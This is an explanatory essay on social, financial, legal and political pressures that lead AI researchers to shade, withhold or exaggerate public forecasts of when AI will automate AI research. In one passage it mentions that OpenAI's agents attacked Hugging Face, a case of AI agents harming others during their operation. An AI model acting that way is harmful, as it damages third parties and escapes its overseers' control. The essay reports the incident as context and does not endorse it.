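Yudkowsky's essay rests on an experiment that psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students sat in a room filling out a questionnaire while smoke came in through a wall vent. The researchers varied who else was in the room and recorded whether anyone reported the smoke.

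| People in the room | Reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| Three students, all real participants | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |

If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and didn't influence one another, at least one would report it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only 38% of the groups, even though the smoke became thick enough to make the students cough. Eight groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

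Yudkowsky explains the result by pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately doubt what everyone appears to believe. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only people who appear calm. According to Katja Grace's 2021 AI Impacts essay, Latané and Darley favoured a slightly different explanation, that people who see relaxed faces around them often don't interpret the smoke as dangerous at all. Participants who stayed in the room tended to say that it probably wasn't smoke.

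If Yudkowsky's account is right, AI researchers surrounded by calm colleagues publicly give forecasts they don't believe, and an anonymous survey would reveal the difference. But the anonymous forecasts would match the public ones if the colleagues have changed what the researchers believe, as Latané and Darley's account suggests.

People may also hold back because they assume someone else will act. A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes another experiment, in which participants overheard someone apparently having a seizure. When they believed four other people were also listening, only 31% tried to help before it ended, compared with 85% in another condition. AI researchers who privately expect a short timeline might leave the warning to someone better known.

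### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm

Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it. He considered it weak evidence of a fire, weaker than smoke under a door. He thought many people were waiting for an event that would let them take AGI seriously without looking foolish, and argued that no such event would come.

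He thought waiting would be a mistake even with plenty of notice, which he didn't expect. In an example he takes from Russell, people who learned that aliens would land in thirty years would begin preparing immediately. As for notice, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw the first one three years later.

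Wright and Fermi knew more than almost anyone about their problems. Progress depends on what the best-informed people know, so people who know less should expect to be surprised even later. Yudkowsky adds that researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with current tools. He estimated that one machine learning graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

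Wright's and Fermi's predictions are memorable because they were wrong, and Yudkowsky accepts that other people said "decades" and were right. He argues that a distant invention and an imminent one feel the same to someone who doesn't yet see how to build it. This is a good argument against confidence in a late date, but it doesn't justify confidence in an early one. It fits best with the broad distributions that Ord recommends.

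The essay also proposes a test for readers who give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and feel too uncertain to act. They can imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same 50% and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels comfortable, they weren't hesitating because of the uncertainty, since the probability hasn't changed.

Yudkowsky predicted that, very soon before AGI, the signs might become so obvious that people would find it acceptable to say AGI was perhaps ten years away. By that standard, it is surprising that people in prominent positions in 2026 openly talk about one or two years. Either the social barrier was weaker than he thought, or AGI is very close. His prediction that experts would keep disagreeing about the evidence has held up better, since Kokotajlo's estimate is 2027 and the expert panel's is 2050.

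### Concern can build without an alarm

Grace agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too cautious about showing concern, but doubts that it paralyses them. In her experience, one person in a smoky room asks whether anyone can smell something, another agrees, and a third gets up to look. She thinks public concern usually grows this way. Scientists began to restrict recombinant DNA experiments after a few became worried and others opposed them, and no single event settled the argument.

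She also disputes the fire alarm metaphor. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing too. Alarms often work for other reasons, such as waking people up or giving them an excuse to leave. People can leave without showing fear if the siren is unbearably loud or the university requires them to go.

If Grace is right, people should find it easier to state a short timeline when they can point to something other than their own judgement. In November 2026, METR's study of Anthropic gave forecasters real information, but it may also have made short timelines easier to state because they could cite an outside organisation. Some of the sudden movement in published dates could therefore reflect views that people already held, though nothing published so far distinguishes this from honest changes of mind.

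A reader of *Beyond fire alarms*, the forum version of Grace's essay, objected that people rarely coordinate well before a disaster, citing COVID-19, Chernobyl and the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Grace accepts that shame delays action, so these cases don't refute the essay, but they do show that delay can be disastrous. Concern would have time to build during a ten-year takeoff, whereas a six-month takeoff might be over before the cautious people had spoken.

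Grace points out that people build fire alarms, usually long before any fire and without needing to look brave. An AI company can similarly commit in advance to act when a measurement crosses a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy contains such a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, but METR's measurement was too close to it to settle whether the company had crossed it, so the evidence was still as arguable as Yudkowsky expected.

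### When forecasters shade and when they exaggerate

Economists have studied the same pressures among people who forecast growth and company earnings. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, begin with an honest forecaster who has some private evidence and also knows what everyone expected beforehand. Her best estimate is a weighted average:

honest forecast = (*τs* + *νμ*)/(*τ* + *ν*)

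Here *s* is the value her private evidence points to, *μ* is the value everyone expected beforehand, and *τ* and *ν* are their respective precisions. If everyone expected the economy to grow by 2%, her evidence points to 6%, and both are equally precise, she should forecast 4%.

Now suppose she mainly wants clients to think she is well informed. They will later see the actual growth rate and judge how close her private evidence came to it. Her best guess is 4%, so she wants them to believe her evidence pointed to 4%. An honest forecaster with that evidence would have said 3%, halfway between 4% and the general expectation. If clients take forecasts at face value, she will therefore expect to look better informed by saying 3% than by giving her true estimate of 4%.

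But clients who know this will stop taking her forecast at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that once clients correctly anticipate her behaviour, there is no equilibrium in which they can work out exactly what her evidence was. Her forecasts then become less precise, though not biased toward the general expectation. She might say only that growth will be "above average". This may be worse for clients, who can correct for shading of a known size but can't recover a number she never gave. Someone who says that AGI "could come sooner than people think" is protected by the same vagueness.

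A contest that only the most accurate forecaster wins has the opposite effect. An honest forecast has the best chance of being right, but many rivals will be close to it. A forecast further from the general expectation is less likely to be right, but fewer people would share the win if it were. When there are many forecasters, each therefore gives private evidence more weight than it deserves. In the example, she would forecast more than 4%.

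The two motives produce different errors. High forecasts tend to be too low when forecasters shade them toward their peers' and too high when forecasters exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies that found exaggeration, so it isn't safe to assume that professional forecasters generally shade their estimates toward one another's. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) later combined reputation, competition and bias in a single model, since one person can feel all of these pressures.

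Economists can run this test because they have decades of forecasts and outcomes. AI forecasters have made far fewer predictions about automated research, and none of the predicted events has happened yet. The models also assume that the audience judges forecasters after seeing the outcome. But a researcher who fears being called a crank is judged much earlier, like the grant applicant, and gains nothing from being closest to the truth years later. Shading is therefore more likely in AI than the evidence from economics suggests, at least where the audience is sceptical.

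For a probability, shading might look like this. A researcher privately gives a 40% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028, peers give 5%, and the researcher puts equal weight on each:

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

Shading an estimate this way can be honest. If the 40% came only from the researcher's own analysis, and the peers are equally good judges with independent evidence, then 22.5% is a reasonable overall estimate. But if the researcher had already allowed for the peers' views in reaching 40%, saying 22.5% counts those views twice. The public number is the same in both cases, so listeners can't tell whether the researcher moved toward the peers out of humility or conformity.

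### How shading feeds an information cascade

Even honest deference misleads listeners who mistake it for independent evidence. In an information cascade, people copy one another's stated views until many statements add very little information.

Suppose one well-known forecaster gives automated research by 2028 a 10% chance, and nine others each independently arrive at 40%. If each of the nine averages their own figure with the famous one, they all publicly say 25%. The ten private estimates average 37%, but the ten public ones average 23.5%. A newcomer sees ten experts who mostly agree and cannot tell that the famous forecast carries 55% of the weight in their average. If the newcomer's own analysis also gives 40%, averaging it with the public view yields about 32%, which then looks like another independent estimate supporting a lower figure.

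Greenblatt tries not to shade his estimates this way. The probabilities he gives, such as his 25% for full automation of AI research within two and a half years, are usually close to what he thinks before deferring to others. After deferring, his view is slightly broader and has a later median, but he also gives a higher probability to a very early date, because some of the people he respects expect one. He admits that he can't fully separate his own view from theirs, since he formed it by talking to them.

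The simplest improvement would be for forecasters to publish both their independent estimate and the one they have adjusted toward their peers' estimates. Readers could then combine the independent estimates themselves and count each person's evidence only once.

In the exchange where he described the stigma, Kokotajlo argued that cascades were one of the main reasons people's timelines were so long. He had asked people for the estimate their own reasoning gave and for their estimate after considering everyone else's. The first tended to be earlier, which he called weak evidence. His opponent worried about a cascade toward short timelines. Kokotajlo had called anything over 20 years a long timeline, although the most thorough forecast then available had a median about 35 years away. The opponent thought this could make newcomers believe that experts had already agreed on a short timeline,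 when few had published a solid defence of one.

Both worries are reasonable, and the second has become more pressing. Many of the people who moved their forecasts to 2027 in November 2026 relied on METR's study of one company. If ten people shorten their timelines after reading the same study, they are all interpreting the same results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten separate studies would be.

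### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

The forecast with the 35-year median came from Cotra's 2020 report. She wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI risk, so the report had unusual influence on what people in the field thought was reasonable. People still dispute whether the date was an honest mistake or was influenced by what seemed respectable.

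The suspicion is that a foundation that said "around 2050" could fund work on AI risk without seeming eccentric, and that researchers who wanted its grants had a reason not to sound much more alarmed than it did. The report's method also left plenty of room for such pressure to affect the date. It estimated the computation needed for transformative AI in several ways, including from the amount of information in the human genome and from all the computation in the evolution of life. The final date depended on how much weight each estimate received, and nobody has an objective way to choose the weights. A recent critic calls the genome and evolution comparisons obviously baseless and finds it more plausible to start from the computation in a single human lifetime, about 10²⁴ operations, which would make transformative AI much easier to build.

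Yudkowsky told Cotra at the time that her premises were clearly false and that, if she insisted on a direction for the error, her timelines were too long. He thinks it would have been better for her to say "I don't know". He has since been scathing about people who believed in a 2050 timeline.

Yudkowsky's opponents answer that forecasts can be too early as well as too late. If the predictions of AGI by 2027 prove much too early, they say, Cotra deserves credit for resisting them. They also don't accept that Yudkowsky only said "I don't know". He made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about 2030, and he tweeted a remark about children not living to see kindergarten, which one critic reads as pointing to about 2028. The critic argues that if AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037, Yudkowsky's implied forecast will have been worse than Cotra's explicit one. Before METR's study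 came out, the critic considered this about as likely as not.

Surveys of other experts also provide evidence that Cotra did not conform. In a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers published three years before her report, the median estimate for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 44 years away, or around 2060. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 121 years. If Cotra had shaded her estimate toward theirs, she would have chosen a date later than 2050.

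A critic would need evidence that Cotra or her colleagues privately expected transformative AI much sooner than they said to show that the report was shaded. Criticism of the method doesn't provide that evidence, because people often make bad assumptions sincerely. If the report was wrong, honest error is the better explanation. Respectability could still explain why so many others readily adopted her date. It might also have affected which assumptions seemed sensible to her, in a way she might not be able to detect.

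### Whether plain speech is cheap

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks speaking candidly does less harm than people expect. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people to say what they believe about the dangers of AI, loudly and often, even if they work in AI policy. He argues that listeners are good at reading social cues. They treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, but are more likely to take a danger seriously if the speaker presents it as obvious and serious.

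He suspects that people who feel uncomfortable contradicting a consensus often conclude that it would go badly, and so fail to notice how receptive many listeners are. The smoke experiment gives this some support because it shows that other people's manner matters. Two actors who only looked unconcerned reduced reporting from 75% to 10%. But the researchers didn't test an actor who stood up and announced a fire, so their result doesn't prove that confident alarm would spread as easily as calm.

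Soares's conversations are also hard to generalise from. People who agree to discuss AI risk with him are probably more open to it than most, and polite listeners who think he is a crank may not say so. Being outspoken about AI risk is part of his job, whereas a junior academic or a congressional aide could lose a lot by sounding like him. A fair test would randomly assign speakers to make the same argument either confidently or apologetically to similar audiences, then measure what the audiences believed and whether they would work with the speaker again.

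Other people who work on AI risk disagreed about how common the problem is. One doubted that the advocates he knew spoke timidly to elected officials. Another replied that very few people consistently say what they believe when the stakes feel high. A moderator of the forum where the essay also appeared wrote that they had been more cautious in the past than they now wished, partly because of advice to be careful. This is first-hand evidence that shading happens, but it doesn't show that speaking plainly would have worked.

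One critic agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed of their beliefs, but thought it was a mistake to treat those beliefs as obvious when the audience doesn't. Soares himself ran into this problem when he wrote that almost nobody who has studied the issue thinks the risk is really small. Readers quickly named informed sceptics who put it at about 1%. A listener who knows of such sceptics has good reason to trust the speaker less.

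Researchers can state a timeline estimate firmly without making the estimate more extreme. Someone who gives a 25% chance of automated research within two and a half years can say so as firmly as someone who gives 90%. A researcher who followed Soares's advice would stop apologizing for the 25%, but the advice is no reason to round it up to "soon" or down to "unlikely".

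## Silence for other reasons: hazards, employers and politics

A researcher who doesn't mind looking foolish may still keep a short timeline private because the reasoning behind it might help someone build dangerous AI, or because publishing it might anger an employer or a government.

### Forecasts whose reasons are dangerous

An information hazard is a true statement that could cause harm if it spreads. In 2021 a former MIRI researcher recalled that people had discouraged them from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. The argument was that a serious conversation about the date among people who followed AI closely would make AI come sooner.

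In the discussion that followed, several people distinguished sharing a date from sharing the reasons for it. An engineer can't use "AGI by 2030" to build anything, but might be able to if the forecaster adds "because this neglected method will work". Naming a well-known method could also be hazardous if most companies doubted it and the forecaster had new evidence in its favour.

The main example was the scaling hypothesis, which holds that AI becomes much more capable if companies train larger models with more data and computing power. One participant thought that early talk of short timelines had encouraged research on scaling, which had encouraged OpenAI to build much larger models. That participant still thought that public discussion did more good than harm. Another accepted the worry for 2017 but not for 2021, because a blog post wouldn't persuade an executive who had seen GPT-3 and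 remained unconvinced. The first replied that most AI companies still didn't believe in scaling, so many could still be persuaded.

Nobody in the exchange traced OpenAI's decision to any particular conversation, so the size of the effect is a guess. A smaller case shows why such effects are hard to estimate. Around 2014, one participant thought of turning songs into images of their frequencies and applying existing image methods to them. The first similar paper they knew of came out in 2018. A blog post might have saved some of those four years, or nobody might have acted on it.

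Secrecy also prevents people from finding out that they are wrong. Someone who thinks combining two known methods will produce AGI within a few years may have missed an obvious flaw. The more dangerous the idea would be if it worked, the more the forecaster needs somebody to check it. Listeners also can't distinguish a forecaster with secret reasons from one with no good reasons. If they sensibly give both little weight, public estimates will tend to put AGI too late, since people who see no path to AGI have less to hide.

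One sceptic doubted that this happens often, because a person with such a secret must know the path to AGI quite precisely. If one person can see it that clearly, others will probably find it soon anyway.

By late 2026, information hazards explain little of the silence outside AI companies, because the usual arguments for a short timeline rely on METR's time horizons, companies' revenues and their reports of how they use AI, which are all public. The hazard is more serious for the kind of discovery Byrnes expects, a new algorithm that runs on little hardware. It also matters inside the companies. McCandlish gave information hazards and commercial secrecy as reasons for Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, though outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

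Researchers in this position can still publish a probability and say that they are withholding part of the argument.

### Whether short timelines attract money

A forecast could speed up AI development without revealing anything technical. An investor who becomes convinced that AGI is near, but not that it is dangerous, may put more money into the race to build it.

One researcher worried about this before publishing a paper on AI progress, but afterwards felt that it hadn't happened. In their experience, very few people sincerely believe in short timelines without being frightened by them. Investors who sound like believers usually mean that AI companies will earn 100 times as much in five years, not that those companies will be able to impose a dictatorship on the world. The venture capitalists who did get excited wanted to fund start-ups that build products on existing language models,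 because most of their funds are too small to invest in the leading companies. The researcher concluded that persuading people to take short timelines seriously is almost the same as persuading them to care about the risk.

This testimony comes from someone with direct experience, but the people who contacted the researcher weren't a representative sample. The researcher also noticed no jump in the share price of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, but the stock's ordinary daily movements would have hidden a modest effect.

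Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was a better test of how investors respond to warnings, and the result was less comforting. Its registration statement contained more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. In the same document, Anthropic told investors that AI might soon be doubling its rate of progress. Investors still wanted several times as many shares as were available, and the offering came to $81 billion, as Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports. Some buyers may have taken the warnings for legal boilerplate, while others may have believed them but reasoned that their own purchase wouldn't change the risk. Either way, investors can hear about rapid progress and extreme danger together and still buy shares.

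The offering also suggests that an independent forecaster now has little influence on investment, since investors can already see from Anthropic's own claims and accounts that AI is advancing quickly. The worry about encouraging investment was more reasonable when few wealthy people had thought about AGI. A similar worry may still apply to statements aimed at governments. A participant in the MIRI discussion made an exception for a famous AI scientist or politician announcing that a focused project could build AGI today, because that might start an international race.

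Some campaigners would rather focus on the danger and leave out the date. One argued that the exact urgency hardly matters once the chance of disaster is above about 5%. That seems right for deciding whether to care, but not for deciding what to do. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is a sensible response if AGI arrives in 2045, but it would come too late if AGI arrives in 2028. Another participant pointed out that people also generally handle dramatic events better if they have had a chance to plan for them.

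### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Employees of AI companies have some of the best evidence about timelines, but are also under the most legal and financial pressure to stay quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been requiring departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

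Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that spring because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

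In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. They wanted companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

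A non-disparagement agreement could stop a former employee from calling a company reckless, even if the criticism rested entirely on public facts. A duty of confidentiality restricts disclosure of the facts themselves. An employee whose timeline depends on an unreleased model's results might be free to say "2028" but not to explain why, leaving listeners as unable to judge the estimate as they would be if the reasons were withheld as an information hazard.

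Companies have cut back non-disparagement terms more than confidentiality terms. In July 2024, McCandlish said that Anthropic would no longer put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements and wouldn't enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Confidentiality agreements are still normal, and companies have legitimate secrets to protect.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, overrides confidentiality in some circumstances. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the act doesn't cover most researchers, and it doesn't protect someone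 who gives confidential evidence to a newspaper or posts it online. A prediction that AI will automate research by 2028 might not count as a specific danger.

Mandatory company reporting could make individual disclosures less important, but Chan and colleagues write that current rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which measurements to report. An employee who knows that automation is moving unusually fast may therefore know something no regulator has been told.

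Equity can also discourage people from speaking, even when no contract mentions speech. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, which draws on CNN, reports that about 96% of Anthropic's staff held shares worth more than $1 million when it went public, and about 600 people held more than $100 million. An analyst quoted there said people had been reluctant to leave because they knew what it would cost them. Someone who wants to stay also has to get on with managers and colleagues. This pressure is hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no record of it.

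### Whether Anthropic's listing restricted its staff

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports, and its shares started trading on 19 November. US securities law limits what a company may say in that period, because publicity can count as an attempt to sell shares. The limits are strictest before the company files publicly, according to Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, and they end 25 days after the listing.

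These rules could discourage an employee from publishing a forecast. A claim that Anthropic's unreleased models will soon automate research could attract buyers for its shares, and a lawyer might advise against making it. But reporting on the listing describes no ban on employees discussing risk or timelines.

The documented restrictions cover other activities. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results, Mint reports. After that, most must schedule their sales well in advance. The stated purpose is partly to let executives share sensitive information with staff more freely, so the policy may leave more employees knowing things they can't repeat outside. Anthropic also told some banks to assign only four people to the offering, probably out of fear of leaks, according to The Korea Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual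 IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026).

People who wanted to talk about danger still did so during the strictest period. Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff signed a public letter about slowing AI, one of the company's senior safety researchers said that AI could kill everyone, and Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports speculation that his call would force Anthropic to amend its filing or delay the offering. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, replied that companies often amend filings, and that disclosing a risk limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster follows. The law therefore gives companies a reason to disclose the dangers they know about, though readers learn much less from a filing about how likely those dangers are.

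The listing could still change behaviour gradually. Legal experts told NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that concern for the share price might cloud management decisions, such as whether to delay a risky model, but they weren't talking about staff speech. Five days after trading began, Axios cited more than two dozen sources on disputes inside Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*. Some researchers wanted to limit access to the most advanced models, and others wanted to stop training them. Information was still reaching reporters, but this doesn't show that employees felt free to speak under their own names.

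### How Washington has answered

US officials have been openly hostile to some warnings about AI. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. That August, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, attacked the view that a sharp takeoff is coming soon. He wrote that the "doomer" story of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because no model had pulled ahead of the others by improving itself and the leading models were performing about equally well.

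He was right that several companies had similar models in 2025, but no AI had yet automated AI research, so this didn't test how sharp a takeoff would be.

In October 2025, after Jack Clark published an essay about his fears, Sacks accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to obtain regulations that would hurt its smaller rivals. Such an accusation can discourage warnings even if it is false, because people may then dismiss any forecast from an AI company's employee as lobbying, and the employee cannot easily prove otherwise.

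Fortune (2026) reports that the government blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, boasted that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever".

Anthropic had resisted the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous weapons, and the June dispute was about whether users could get round one model's safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*. None of these disputes was about timelines. Semafor adds that most of them improved Anthropic's reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. Still, a company that has lost government business over one safety position may hesitate to announce another. Anthropic told investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened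 scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

Officials have been more willing to discuss the forecasts than these attacks suggest. In May 2025 Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance said the difficulty was that China might not pause too. The next month, Jill Tokuda, a Democratic member of the House committee on competition with China, asked witnesses whether a country could lose control of a superintelligence. In July 2026 Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Congressional staff seldom speak on the record, so it is harder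 to know what they think of people who raise the subject with them.

Political resistance seems to depend more on what a speaker wants than on the date they give. Vance could read a scenario about 2027 without committing himself to anything, whereas a proposal to slow down conflicts with the administration's policy. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* reports that Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States rejects international oversight of AI. A researcher who gives a short timeline because they want such oversight is therefore likely to meet resistance even from an official who finds the timeline plausible.

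### Why more than a thousand employees signed a letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories passed 1,200 the next day and later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

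These employees took much less risk than the 13 people who had signed in 2024, because their bosses had signed as well. The signatories included Amodei, his co-founders Clark and Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Altman said the company had helped to shape the wording.

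The request was also easy to support. OpenAI said the world would need to slow progress "at some point in the future", without committing anyone to a date. The signers acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, so they weren't accusing their own employer of doing wrong by continuing.

Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers (24%) are anonymous in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made on the first day. In 2024, 46% of the signers were anonymous. Some may have wanted privacy or worried about reactions outside the company. But almost a quarter of the people willing to support a mild request wouldn't do so by name, even with their leaders' approval, so more controversial opinions probably remain much harder to express.

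Two months later, Chan and 21 colleagues, including Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, published their paper on an intelligence explosion. Qubit reports that they stressed they were giving their own views rather than their employers'. That disclaimer lets a company's scientist support a warning without making it company policy. Writing jointly also means that no author has to give a personal estimate. They agreed that readers should take full automation of AI research within a few years seriously, but someone who gives it a 15% chance could sign that as easily as someone who gives it 70%.

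Seniority also makes it easier to speak openly. Pachocki had already written under his own name that no lab could responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Clark had given explicit probabilities for AI building its own successor. Chief scientists and co-founders help decide what their companies will tolerate, so junior researchers can't assume they have the same freedom.

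Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had much less power. He had worked on the main training stage of language models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post had more than 115 million views by the following day.

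Coxon gave up money to do this, but less than a longer-serving colleague would have. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before any of their equity vested. He argued that this made him more credible because he could no longer gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he was also criticising. Under the exit terms that Kokotajlo refused in 2024, criticism like this could have put that equity at risk. A November issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter lists Coxon as having pledged to donate his equity.

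Evan Hubinger, a former colleague of Coxon's who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the fullest account of the exchange, also quotes him as saying that Anthropic is "trying its best". So an employee could state an alarming probability in public during the strictest part of the quiet period, at least if he was senior and defended the company's intentions.

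Recent events had made all of these warnings easier to give. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier in July, so employees could point to a real event instead of asking people to trust a forecast. Coxon called such incidents "warning shots" and thought they made informal agreements to slow down more thinkable. The letter's timing fits this explanation, but the companies' approval probably did at least as much to attract its many signatures. Although the attack gave every employee the same reason to worry, a large share of those who signed still wanted their names left off.

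Unlike the letter and the paper, Coxon gave a date. He told The Wall Street Journal that, in the most aggressive scenarios, events could be out of control by the end of 2027. He no longer worked for an AI company when he said this.

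## Pressures to state earlier or more dramatic dates

Coxon gave up money by speaking out, but an alarming or exciting forecast can also attract investors to a company, donations to a charity or readers to a writer. If these rewards affect what people say, public estimates of when AI will automate AI research could be too early, even though fear of ridicule pushes many researchers to give later dates.

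### The "AI timelines scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) that people seeking money for AI projects have a reason to say AI is near, because a project is worth more if it can succeed soon. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later made it a flagship project with a planned budget of about a billion euros, but nobody had simulated a human brain by 2019.

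Secrecy also worried Taylor. An AI organisation had claimed that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, but that it had to keep many of its reasons secret because they would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a very good lie because nobody could disprove it.

Taylor also thought the field discouraged doubters. When Gary Marcus wrote on Twitter that deep learning still needed to be extended to reasoning, other researchers criticised him without claiming that it could already reason. If everyone knew about this weakness, she argued, they should have expected AGI later. This is her weakest example. One reader pointed out that Marcus had added that he'd been saying much the same since 2012, so his critics may have objected to him claiming credit. Someone else she quoted said she had taken the remark out of context, and she apologised.

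Taylor compared the situation to a pyramid scheme, which works the same way whether or not the person running it knows it is one. She didn't mean that everyone involved was lying.

Scott Alexander objected that she had counted the pressures on only one side. He compared this to listing reasons why people might be biased towards the Democratic Party, which proves little without a similar list for the Republicans. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about dates, but said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits, and that many of those she criticised were professors. He suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

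Taylor answered that one essay can't cover everything, and that a court doesn't refuse to hear one side's case because the other side could also make one. She accepted that people faced pressure towards mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines. But she didn't think she could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines without lying.

Another commenter more or less outlined that essay. In 2019 most AI researchers expected AGI to be far off and associated short timelines with hype. Those who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, feared that hype would cost them their grants again. Alexander therefore had the stronger argument about which way the overall bias runs. If a diligent critic could find a list like Taylor's whichever way it ran, her list is almost no evidence of its direction. The list does show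 that pressures towards early dates exist, which is all that some of her replies claimed.

The people she criticised have since received a more favourable assessment. One participant who had been sceptical in 2019 wrote six years later that these "AI boosters" had been "straightforwardly directionally correct", whatever their incentives. The boosters could still have been right for bad reasons, so this doesn't show that money had no effect on what they said.

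Anthropic's redactions to METR's report have brought back the problem with secrecy in a milder form. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much".

This is still much better than the case Taylor described, because METR's staff saw the evidence. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have used secrecy to exaggerate, since in August it had claimed less acceleration than METR thought the evidence supported.

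### Anthropic's official forecast

Anthropic has made the most specific forecast of any AI company. In a March 2025 blog post about its AI policy recommendations to the White House, it said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, had defined this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can be run as millions of copies.

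In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt found that Anthropic stated its forecast more strongly in some places than in others. In its blog post, Anthropic wrote "we expect" and cited an essay by Amodei. But Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In the document it sent to the government, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

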